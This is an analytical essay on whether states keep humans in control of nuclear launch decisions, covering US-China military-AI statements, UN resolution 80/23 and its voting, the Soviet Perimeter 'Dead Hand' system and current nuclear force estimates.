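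American conduct suggests the same. In February 2023 the State Department published a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which included a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. The version that other governments joined that November left the sentence out. The omission probably made the declaration easier for others to join. It did not mark a change of policy, because the Pentagon had made the same pledge in its posture review four months before the declaration first appeared, and the United States kept repeating it.

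At the next summit in the Seoul series, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about a third of the governments present endorsed the closing declaration. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

The Trump administration has since held its own talks with Xi. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

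The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI to the television network CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him putting it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
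- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These three promises differ. The one about "any military decisions" would cover even a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. The other two cover only "major" actions, a word Bessent did not define. A nuclear strike is major by any standard, so all three cover automated nuclear retaliation. But "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", and a person who switched on a retaliatory machine in advance might count as involved.

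No written statement released after the talks recorded this agreement, as Voice of America pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. China's account called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase refers to AI in general, not weapons specifically. Bessent, who does not run the armed forces, also called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements, which gave him a reason to make it sound firm. The Lima statement was narrower, but each government put it in writing.

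UN talks on autonomous weapons ended the same week with an agreement to keep talking, which left open whether any future rules would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The United States was willing to endorse the principle of human involvement in a conversation with its chief rival, but it resisted a text that might one day limit its weapons.

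That position suits a government that wants freedom to develop drones and missile defences, but it does little to help one threaten China with an automatic response. Automation could add most to the credibility of threats like an American one to fight a nuclear power for Taiwan. If Washington had wanted Beijing to fear an automatic response there, Shenzhen would have been a natural place to hint at one in private. Nobody outside the room can rule out that it did. But Bessent afterwards described the opposite message, and such public reassurance would make a private hint less convincing.

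### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico drafted the UN resolution on nuclear command systems and began consultations on it in July 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored it. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Michael Klare, who writes for the Arms Control Association's journal, called it the Assembly's first attempt to address the subject (Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

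In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies declaring that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily, within the limits of national security, how they put this into practice. Resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, so the demand has only political force.

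The demand is broader than the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers whole systems, from the warning sensors to the radio links. Its wording, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", means it also applies to older automation without AI, such as Perimeter.

The wording still leaves gaps like those in the national pledges. "Oversight" might mean only the power to stop the machine, and a leader who switched the machine on in advance could claim to have initiated the decision.

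Before the full Assembly voted, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on 31 October on the whole text and separately on two of its paragraphs. One paragraph expressed concern about AI's technical flaws, such as malfunctions, hacking and "hallucinations" (false outputs that look plausible). The other put the subject on the agenda for the following year. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records how each country voted in the committee.

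| State | Paragraph on AI's flaws | Paragraph on the 2026 agenda | Whole resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China, India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained |

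All nine states voted the same way on the whole text in December. The three other opponents in that vote were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

The committee held no separate vote on the demand for human control. Members can ask for a vote on a single paragraph, and at this session they often did. One Japanese resolution on disarmament had eighteen such votes. No state has therefore voted against human control as a separate question. A government that objected to only three sentences of the resolution containing that demand would look the same in the final tally as one that objected to all of it.

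### The reasons governments gave

France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States on the day of the committee vote. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments complained that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They also repeated their 2022 pledge on human control in "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The Trump administration therefore endorsed this broad wording seven months before its report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

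The complaint has some basis. The Assembly mentioned opportunities for AI only in disarmament work such as verification and in reducing risk "in support of nuclear disarmament". It said nothing about AI that might help a command system work better, for example by recognising a false alarm. Switzerland voted for the resolution but told the committee that the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). It also abstained on the paragraph about technical flaws, which Swiss diplomats thought confused ordinary digital risks with those specific to AI.

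Japan abstained on the text as a whole because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. India's delegate said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but objected that states lacked a common understanding of some of the concepts, that AI might improve nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

Egypt voted in favour but had the opposite complaint, that Mexico had given up much of the original ambition in order to win over the nuclear-armed states, who "still elected to turn their back". If Egypt is right, the sponsors had already removed some of the wording those states disliked and still did not win their support.

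The other governments' motives are harder to establish. On 3 November, Israel's delegate explained the country's votes on two other nuclear texts but did not mention this one. For Russia, China, Pakistan and North Korea, the best guide is how they voted and acted on related questions.

### Were they keeping automation possible?

The least charitable explanation is that the states that opposed the resolution want to be free to automate their weapons. The resolution isn't binding, which lends this explanation some support. Voting yes would have had little downside, and a government already committed to human control could have gained some goodwill by doing so.

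But many countries without nuclear weapons also did not support the text. Japan, South Korea and all 29 NATO members that have no nuclear weapons of their own abstained in the committee. They may have been supporting their nuclear-armed allies, although Australia, which also relies on American protection, voted in favour. A government could evidently decline to support the text for reasons unrelated to any plan for its own missiles.

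The vote also does not separate the states likely to want automated retaliation from the unlikely ones. North Korea has a law on automatic strikes, yet it voted the same way as France on the resolution as a whole. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular nuclear-armed state wants to keep automated retaliation possible. Suppose also that a state that wants this would withhold its support 95% of the time, and that a nuclear-armed state that doesn't would still withhold it 80% of the time, since such states dislike most UN texts about their weapons. If the state withholds its support, the observer's estimate should rise only to about 12%.

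A vote against could in principle hint to enemies that a state's weapons might fire without a human order, but only if the state did not then contradict the hint. The three Western governments contradicted it at once by repeating their pledge of human control. Russia did so within months, when it told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it ensures decisive human involvement. North Korea did not need to hint, because it had already published its law.

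### Hostility to the United Nations

Klare links the American vote to the Trump administration's dislike of international controls on AI, and there is strong evidence of that dislike. On the same day in December, the Assembly also voted on a more general resolution about military AI, which authorised informal talks in Geneva. In its *Explanation of vote* on that resolution, the United States promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and warned of centralised control over American "warfighters". It had supported a similar resolution in 2024, under Biden.

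However, Washington did not give this reason for its vote on nuclear command. Its joint explanation with Britain and France does not mention UN control of AI. Comparing the votes on three resolutions the Assembly adopted that day also shows that the American reason cannot explain how US allies voted.

| State | Nuclear command systems | Military AI in general | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
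| United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain, France | Against | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
| China | Abstained | In favour or absent | Abstained |
| India, Pakistan | Abstained | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |

Britain and France opposed only the text about nuclear command, not UN discussion of military AI or autonomous weapons, so the nuclear part seems to have been the sensitive one for them. They also voted against returning to nuclear command in 2026. Mexico had assured the committee that the resolution proposed no new mechanism or process and would cost nothing (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025), but a nuclear-armed government might reasonably expect an annual debate to be uncomfortable. The United States shared the British and French objections and had another of its own.

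Russia, by contrast, persuaded another UN committee to approve its draft on AI governance in November 2026, with North Korea among the co-sponsors, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft passed by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) mentions objections from the United States and the European Union. The draft would affirm the UN's role only in discussions of non-military uses of AI.

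Russia and North Korea therefore object to the UN dealing with AI in their armed forces, but not to it dealing with AI in general. Their objection is not specific to nuclear retaliation. It is consistent with a wish to keep automation possible, but equally consistent with ordinary military secrecy and with Russia's opposition to all three texts in 2025.

### Objections to the wording

A government could also agree with the principle but find the text too broad. The Western pledge covers "all actions critical to" a decision on nuclear use, whereas the Assembly's demand covers the systems themselves. A command network contains thousands of automatic parts, including computers that filter radar data and radios that relay messages. No one has defined how much "control and oversight" each would need. India's remark about concepts that states do not yet share fits this objection, as does Switzerland's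 comment that the text ignored the specific problems of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons.

Russia may have felt the same, since it had earlier objected to undefined terms such as "meaningful human control". But Russia later promised "decisive human involvement" in its own report without defining the term, which makes the argument less persuasive.

The other possible objection is to the resolution's language on disarmament. The resolution opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and its demand for human control applies "pending" that elimination. In the same statement, the three Western governments said they could not support five other nuclear resolutions because these contained language "incompatible with our security considerations". They did not say this about Mexico's text. Still, these governments routinely oppose resolutions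 on nuclear weapons drafted by countries that have none, so it would have been unusual for them not to oppose Mexico's.

Objections to the text explain the British, French and Indian votes better than a secret interest in automation does, because all three states gave specific reasons and restated their position on human control while doing so. The American vote probably reflected both the shared objection and the administration's hostility to the UN. The evidence on Russia is mixed, because it resists UN scrutiny of military AI in every form but also has the best-known automatic system to protect. China's abstention is hard to interpret. China did not oppose the general text on military AI, and in Lima it had accepted human control over the decision, so it may have considered the wider demand on command systems too intrusive, given how little it says about its own systems.

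### After the vote

Governments met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the talks on military AI that the general resolution had authorised. They were the first UN-sponsored talks of this kind, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). In early December, at the end of a conference in New York, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons appealed for human control over those weapons. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

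Analysts disagree about how much resolution 80/23 achieved. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, calls the resolution a key platform for further dialogue about human control of nuclear command. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, gives a more sceptical assessment, citing great-power rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

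The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026. The most informative step a sponsor could take there is to ask for a separate vote on the paragraph demanding human control. Britain, France and the United States could then support that paragraph and reject the rest, if their stated objections are their real ones. A vote against the paragraph would be much harder to explain by the benefits of AI or a dislike of disarmament texts.

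## The Soviet Perimeter system and what its builders said it was for

Perimeter, a back-up command system that the Soviet Union tested in 1984, is the closest any state is known to have come to automating retaliation. It could order a massive nuclear strike after an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. People who worked on it disagree about whether it could do this without human help. They mostly describe its purpose as ensuring retaliation if the leaders were dead, and Moscow kept the system secret from the country it might have wanted to deter.

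In the 1990s, during or after the collapse of the Soviet Union, Soviet officers and engineers described Perimeter's machinery to a former enemy. Their testimony is therefore more direct evidence of motive than pledges and UN votes, which governments make with appearances in mind, though it has problems of its own.

### From a crisis to a launch

Bruce Blair, a former American missile-launch officer, described the system in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), a newspaper article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials confirmed key details. The journalist Nicholas Thompson added more in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), drawing on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet rocket forces. Put together, their accounts give this sequence:

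1. The system stays off in peacetime. In a crisis the General Staff, which runs the armed forces, sends a message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contains part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles, and without it the station cannot order a launch.
2. Sensors watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Isegoria (2009), a blog that quotes Thompson's article, lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors.
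3. Electronic equipment registers whether the station has lost contact with the General Staff. If the link still works, the generals can give the order themselves.
4. If there have been explosions and the link is dead, the matter passes to a small crew in a protected bunker.
5. The station sends a launch order, complete with unlock codes, through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites up to 600 miles away. Command rockets at those sites record the order and fire themselves.
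6. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order by radio. The missiles below launch without any action by their own crews.

On 13 November 1984 the Soviets tested the whole launch chain. The General Staff sent its message from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The station near Moscow then passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a large SS-18 missile there. The SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence officials tracked two launches 40 minutes apart and, according to Blair, the test seemed unremarkable to them.

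Whether this counts as automated retaliation depends on the bunker crew's role. Blair wrote that the crew only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that summarised Thompson's article, wrote that one man with a launch button had the authority to retaliate. The crew Blair described is close to being part of the machine, whereas a man with real authority could refuse to launch.

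### Six accounts that do not match

Most of the other testimony comes from interviews that John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst, conducted mainly in Moscow between 1990 and 1994. The interviews appear in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), and in a report for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). The table lists four of his interviewees alongside Blair and Yarynich.

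| Witness | Position | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Senior rocket-forces general in charge of control systems | In place, and needs nobody to push a button, but switched off except in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | General Staff officer who wrote its main work on strategy | Considered, judged too dangerous and not developed in practice |
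| Vitalii Kataev, 1993 | Adviser on arms industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee | Exists; leaders release it in a crisis and local sensors do the rest |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Deputy director of the main missile research institute | His team designed it, but the head of the General Staff rejected it |
| Blair, 1993 | American analyst citing Russian designers and operators | Exists, with a small crew for mechanical tasks |
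| Yarynich, 2009, through Thompson | Retired colonel of the rocket forces | Exists, with launch authority passing to the people in the bunker |

None of them disputes that the command rockets existed, and they accept that missiles could receive an order from one in flight and fire automatically. They disagree about what launches the command rocket. For a state trying to tie its own hands, that is the step that matters, because everything after it only carries out an order.

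Surikov contradicted General Korobushin, who told an American in 1992 that the automatic trigger was in place. Surikov told Hines that two superiors had approved his design for such a trigger, including the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry. By his account, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, evidently after Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984.

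The two accounts may refer to different designs, which would reconcile them. In the version Kataev described to Hines, each command rocket had its own trigger, fed by sensors for light, seismic shock, radiation and air density. Once a decision-maker in Moscow released a central block, no further human action was needed. In Blair's version, a single crewed radio station formed the order. Akhromeev may have rejected the crewless version while the crewed one went ahead. That would fit what Surikov, Blair and Yarynich said, and perhaps Danilevich too. It would also mean that Korobushin and Kataev were exaggerating, or describing a design as if it were a deployed system.

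Danilevich's answers are still hard to interpret. He first said that a rocket would go up after seismic readings showed a massive strike, "the same as you had". Hines and colleagues record the interviewer replying that in the American system a person had to push a button first. Danilevich agreed, and a little later said that the Soviets had dropped the idea of automating that step because doing so could start a war by accident.

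Hines concluded that the Soviets very probably deployed the command rockets by the mid-to-late 1970s. He thought the automatic trigger reached the design stage and possibly a prototype, but found it unclear whether they ever fully deployed it. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the Pentagon report in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials*, which notes that Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga both believed the automatic version became operational.

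### How far to trust the interviews

Hines tried to get into the Soviet archives, but documents from after 1963 were practically closed. He relied on interviews instead, knowing the weaknesses of memory. Where he could, he saw people alone, asked them all the same questions and did not tell them what other witnesses had claimed. Some were frightened of being alone with a foreigner, and a few said nothing useful until he had been meeting them for three or four years.

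These precautions partly failed for Perimeter. Korobushin gave his account in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part, so the two witnesses who said most firmly that the automatic trigger existed are not independent. Four days later, Hines described "Dead Hand" to Danilevich before asking him about it. The interviews with Korobushin and Surikov survive only as notes. Danilevich's was taped, but some words are unclear where he says what became of the idea.

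Korobushin also had a reason to boast. When Hines asked him about Presidential Directive 59, an American policy that commentators linked to early strikes on the Soviet leadership, he replied that the directive would have been futile because the Soviet system would fire even if every leader were dead. Hines remembered him speaking spontaneously and angrily. By contrast, Danilevich and Surikov gained nothing obvious by speaking of a rejection. Surikov was admitting that the head of the General Staff had turned down his design.

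A fellow general, Iurii Kirshin, told Hines that Korobushin knew the technology but that the rocket forces did not see the most sensitive war plans, which a small group in the General Staff controlled. Danilevich belonged to that group, so he is the better witness on what the leadership had decided to do, while Korobushin is the better witness on what equipment was deployed. Their answers about limited nuclear strikes support this. Korobushin said the Soviets had never considered them "even in theory", whereas Danilevich described exercises built around them.

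Yarynich did not belong to Hines's group. He spent his later years arguing for openness about nuclear command, and Hoffman (2012) wrote after his death that he had taken personal risks to break down secrecy. He is therefore unlikely to have invented his account, though he had worked on these systems and may have judged their purpose favorably.

### The preliminary command

Separate evidence comes from Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s. He wrote notes by hand in a copy of a reference book on Russian nuclear forces. Pavel Podvig, an analyst who had many conversations with him, published and explained two of the notes on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

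Khromov separated three Soviet terms that Western writers often confuse. A *vstrechnyy* ("meeting") strike is launch on warning, an *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike is launch under attack, and an *otvetnyy* ("answering") strike is launched after the attack is over. According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on launching before the first explosion. He said its leaders would prepare between the warning and the first impact, but could order the launch only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

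In those minutes they could issue what Podvig calls a preliminary command. It raised the forces' readiness and made a launch physically possible, presumably by removing some of the locks. It also authorised the military to retaliate if certain conditions were met. Confirmed explosions on Soviet soil seem to have been a necessary condition, and loss of contact with the leadership was probably another. The command closely resembles the message that switches on the radio station in Blair's account, and may be the same message.

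The Soviets insisted on detecting nuclear explosions because they could not fully trust their sensors to warn of an attack, and an explosion on Soviet territory left little room for error. An American president could normally expect both satellites and radars to confirm an attack with time to spare, but the Soviet system could not offer that because of geography. Danilevich recalled false alarms caused by flocks of geese.

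Waiting for a nuclear explosion before retaliating was risky, because the first warheads might land on Moscow and kill the leaders who had to give the order. The preliminary command reduced that risk by letting them give permission in advance, without doing anything irreversible on the basis of a radar warning. Podvig therefore thinks the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 were less dangerous than people usually believe, since nobody would have fired on a warning alone.

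Korobushin, however, said that his main objective was to build a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches, and that he believed he had achieved it. By his figures, radar confirmed an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact and an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, so leaders could deliberate for more than ten minutes and still fire in time. Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first in a crisis, because informed people doubted that their forces could ride out an attack. The equipment may have allowed an early launch that the rules forbade. Khromov was describing the rules, and Podvig adds that leaders had no way to skip the preliminary command.

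### A dead leader or an unwilling one

Fear of decapitation is the most common motive in the testimony. The journalist David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Cold War arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear took hold among Soviet leaders in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Kataev thought those missiles could have only one purpose, to hit the leadership in Moscow. He also said that leaders would release the automatic trigger expecting that they would all be dead by the time it fired.

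They had good technical reasons to worry. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the rocket forces' scientific committee, told Hines that only one military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that after a full-scale attack the country could launch just 2% of its missiles, while the rocket forces' institute put the figure at 10%. Danilevich said that planners considered 10% of the original arsenal enough to do unacceptable damage. By Kalashnikov's estimate, the Soviet Union could not have retaliated effectively even if its leaders were determined to.

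Perimeter addresses this weakness but does almost nothing to change a leader's resolve. Suppose an American planner thinks that a surprise attack has an 80% chance of killing or isolating the Soviet leaders, and that they would retaliate half the time otherwise. Without a back-up, the chance of retaliation is 20% × 50%, or 10%. A back-up that works 60% of the time when the leaders are killed or isolated adds 80% × 60%, or 48 percentage points, which brings the total to 58%. But if the leaders are certain to survive with their communications intact, the chance is 50% with or without Perimeter.

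Because Perimeter checks for contact with the General Staff, it leaves the decision to Soviet leaders as long as they can be reached, and they are the people whose nerve an enemy might doubt. Herman Kahn's imaginary computer would have fired even if the president was alive and had changed his mind. With Perimeter, leaders lose the ability to withdraw their permission only if they are killed or cut off.

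Soviet officials knew that their leaders might hesitate. Danilevich said that when Leonid Brezhnev was asked to push a button for a mock retaliatory strike during a 1972 exercise, Brezhnev turned pale, trembled and repeatedly asked for assurance that it was only an exercise. Igor Illarionov, an aide to the defence minister Dmitri Ustinov, said that neither Khrushchev nor Brezhnev wanted to take personal responsibility for a launch. Yarynich told Thompson approvingly that Perimeter would "remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military".

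This is the best evidence that Perimeter had something to do with willpower, and it is suggestive. But neither Danilevich nor Illarionov connected those memories with Perimeter. The system would also have been a poor solution to leaders' reluctance, because it hands the decision back to any leader who can still communicate.

### Giving leaders a reason to wait

Thompson offers a different explanation in a passage quoted by The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), where he says that the Soviets "also built the system to deter themselves". A leader who hears that missiles are on their way and believes his own forces will be useless in fifteen minutes is under great pressure to fire at once. If he trusts a system to retaliate after his death, he can switch it on and wait to see whether the warning is real.

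Suppose a Soviet leader thinks there is a 20% chance that a warning is genuine. If he fires immediately, there is an 80% chance that he has started a nuclear war by mistake. If he waits and has no back-up, retaliation after a real attack might succeed only 10% of the time, so the chance that a real attack goes unanswered is 20% × 90%, or 18%. A back-up that works 60% of the time reduces that risk to 8%.

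For this purpose, the leader has to trust the machine, but the enemy does not need to know about it. A commitment device aimed at an adversary works only if the adversary knows about it, so this purpose fits a secret system much better.

Thompson heard this explanation 25 years after the 1984 test, and it makes the builders look good. Khromov's notes support it indirectly, because a rule against firing before the first explosion would be hard for leaders to accept unless they trusted something to retaliate after they were gone. Surikov's claim that the real plan was to strike first counts against it. The explanation also assumes that the system would not fire by mistake. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis, the only time anyone would switch the system on.

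### What secrecy says about deterring Washington

The Soviets never announced Perimeter, which is strange if they built it to frighten the United States. Sixteen years after Blair's article, former top officials at the State Department and the White House had never heard of the system. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, that the Soviets had built a doomsday device, Woolsey answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Both accounts appear in an extract from Thompson's article in Ricorant's *Mertvaya Ruka. Perfect* (2009).

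The 1984 test could have been a private hint, since American intelligence was able to watch it, but it looked like a routine pair of missile tests and so could do little to change an enemy's mind. Thompson, as quoted in The Dish, said the Soviets were extremely secretive by habit and feared that the United States would find a way to disable the system if it knew about it. That fear suggests that the aim was assured retaliation.

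The Soviets did try to make their threats believable, but by other means. Hines asked Danilevich whether they had wanted Americans to think that retaliation was inevitable. Danilevich said yes, and cited the official line that even one American nuclear weapon would bring a full nuclear response. Officials at every level, from the defence minister down, repeated it. He then told Hines that this was propaganda, and that if a real strike had come, "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do".

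Kataev also agreed enthusiastically that the official line was meant to deter. Hines then asked him what the Politburo would really have done after two or three nuclear strikes on remote bases in Siberia. After a long pause, Kataev said he did not know.

The men who made this threat privately doubted that they would carry it out, which is the problem automation is supposed to solve. Perimeter could not have solved it, because a few explosions in Siberia would have left Moscow's communications working and the decision with the Politburo. The Soviets had a semi-automatic command system while they faced this serious credibility problem, but they did not use the system to solve it.

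### The American answer

The United States faced the same danger of decapitation and built many of the same parts. From 1961 to 1990 its air force kept a command aircraft, called Looking Glass, airborne around the clock, with a general on board who could take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Navy aircraft have since taken over the role. Until 1991 the country also had its own command rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which were Minuteman missiles carrying a radio transmitter instead of a warhead.

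Americans also built sensors to detect nuclear explosions. According to an extract from Thompson's article in Lovegood (2009), they never joined the rockets and the sensors into one automatic system because they feared accidents. People launched the rockets and flew in the aircraft.

The United States could do without the automatic link partly because it was more willing to delegate the authority to fire. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had standing authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Nearly the same conditions would set off Perimeter. He called this predelegation an American version of the doomsday machine, "with less technical gadgetry".

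Moscow was much less willing to trust distant officers. Akhromeev told Hines that in the early 1970s the General Staff set out to gain absolute control over nuclear weapons so that nobody could use them without permission. Danilevich said it turned only afterward to "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch. With its commanders locked out, the General Staff needed a way to release the weapons if it was destroyed. Perimeter provided one by sending the unlock codes to a single bunker and from there straight to the missiles, bypassing the officers in the field. This concern for central control explains the automatic parts of the system at least as well as a wish to look resolute.

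The Soviets were also copying the Americans. Korobushin named the American flying command posts among the things that made him fear an attack, and said that in 1977 his side developed "a similar but better system". Danilevich told Hines that the Americans had command rockets first. According to *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, published by the Nautilus Institute, "enduring control of surviving forces" is still one of the four basic functions of the American system. Engineers in both countries were working on how to get an order through, and that order could come from a person or a machine.

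### Perimeter since the Cold War

Korobushin in 1992 and Blair in 1993 both said that the system still existed, and Blair added that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. Official confirmation came in December 2011, when Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He said that if a launch signal could not reach some of the launchers, the command could come from Perimeter's rockets. He was describing a back-up radio link for launch orders, and did not mention a machine that decides whether to launch.

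It is less clear how leaders would use the system now. Podvig sees no reason for the basic principles to have changed, although President Vladimir Putin has described a scenario that sounds like firing on warning. Russia's early-warning network has improved, but geography still gives Russian leaders little time. Russia's 2026 pledge of "decisive human involvement" is compatible with a system that a leader must switch on and a crew must operate.

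Perimeter returned to the news in the summer of 2025. In late July President Donald Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to end the war in Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote online that each new ultimatum was a step towards war with the United States. Trump called him a "failed former President" and told him to watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev replied on Telegram that Trump should remember his favourite films about the walking dead and how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, adding with some irony that it did not exist in nature.

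The next day Trump announced he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say whether they carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered. On 4 August the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said everyone should be very careful with nuclear rhetoric. He played down the order, noting that American submarines are always on duty, and said President Putin's position was the one that mattered.

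Medvedev's threat looks like one official's rhetoric. He has no known part in ordering a nuclear launch, which Russian doctrine reserves for the president. He named no action that would set the system off, and he made the threat in a joke about zombies. Russian forces did not visibly change their posture, and the Kremlin responded in calmer terms. A state that wanted to commit itself would have had its president or its rocket commander say what would set the system off.

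A more suspicious reading is that the Kremlin finds it useful to have someone make threats it can disown, since Putin has kept Medvedev in office through years of similar remarks. If so, the Kremlin was causing a little fear while risking very little. But a threat it can disown days later leaves it free to back down, which is the opposite of tying its hands, and Trump first responded by announcing a military move of his own.

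### Measuring Perimeter against the four signs

Whether a machine would have made the final decision depends on the version of the system. In Surikov's design it would have, once leaders had switched the system on, but on balance the evidence suggests that Akhromeev rejected that design. The system that the Soviets tested in 1984 seems to have left the last step to a few people in a bunker. They would have had no contact with any superior and clear instructions about what silence meant, so their presence may have made less difference than "human in the loop" suggests.

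The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter, and Americans learned of it from retired officers. Since Karakaev's interview, any government can know that the system exists. Russia has therefore come closer than the Soviet Union did to informing its adversaries, although it has never published the conditions under which Perimeter would act.

Perimeter was not hard to cancel either, as long as someone in authority was alive. It was off in peacetime, leaders chose whether to activate it, and the decision to launch stayed with them while the link to the General Staff worked. After a successful decapitation strike, nobody outside the bunker could have stopped it, but by then it would have been too late to deter the attack.

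When the witnesses explained what Perimeter was for, they talked about dead leaders, broken cables, false alarms and unauthorised launches. When Danilevich did talk about persuading the Americans that retaliation was inevitable, he said that early-warning sensors, hardened silos and mobile missiles backed up the message. He did not include Dead Hand, although Hines had just mentioned it to him as an example.

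## Nuclear forces and command systems in service today

As far as outsiders know, only Russia's Perimeter system comes close to ordering nuclear retaliation by itself. The United States, Russia and China are mostly buying missiles and submarines that can survive an attack, along with sensors and networks that speed up warnings and orders.

A government's silos and submarines are harder to fake than its promises, because they cost billions and foreign satellites can count them. Hardware is therefore good evidence of whether a state could retaliate, but much weaker evidence of who or what would make that decision, which depends mainly on software and standing orders.

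### How much retaliation is already assured

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI, estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Of those, between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

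The table combines their figures for Russia and China with American ones from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). The estimate of deployed Russian warheads comes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as reported in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads available for use | About 3,700 | About 4,400 | About 620 |
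| Warheads deployed | About 1,770 | About 1,770 | Perhaps up to 34 |
| Nuclear missile submarines | 14 | About 12 | 6 |

All the warhead figures are estimates, and they have become less certain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026, ending the two governments' official declarations of their counts. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads US Strategic Command, told Congress in March that Russia had about 4,600 usable warheads, about 200 more than Kristensen and Korda estimate. Their figure for China rests partly on private remarks by American officials.

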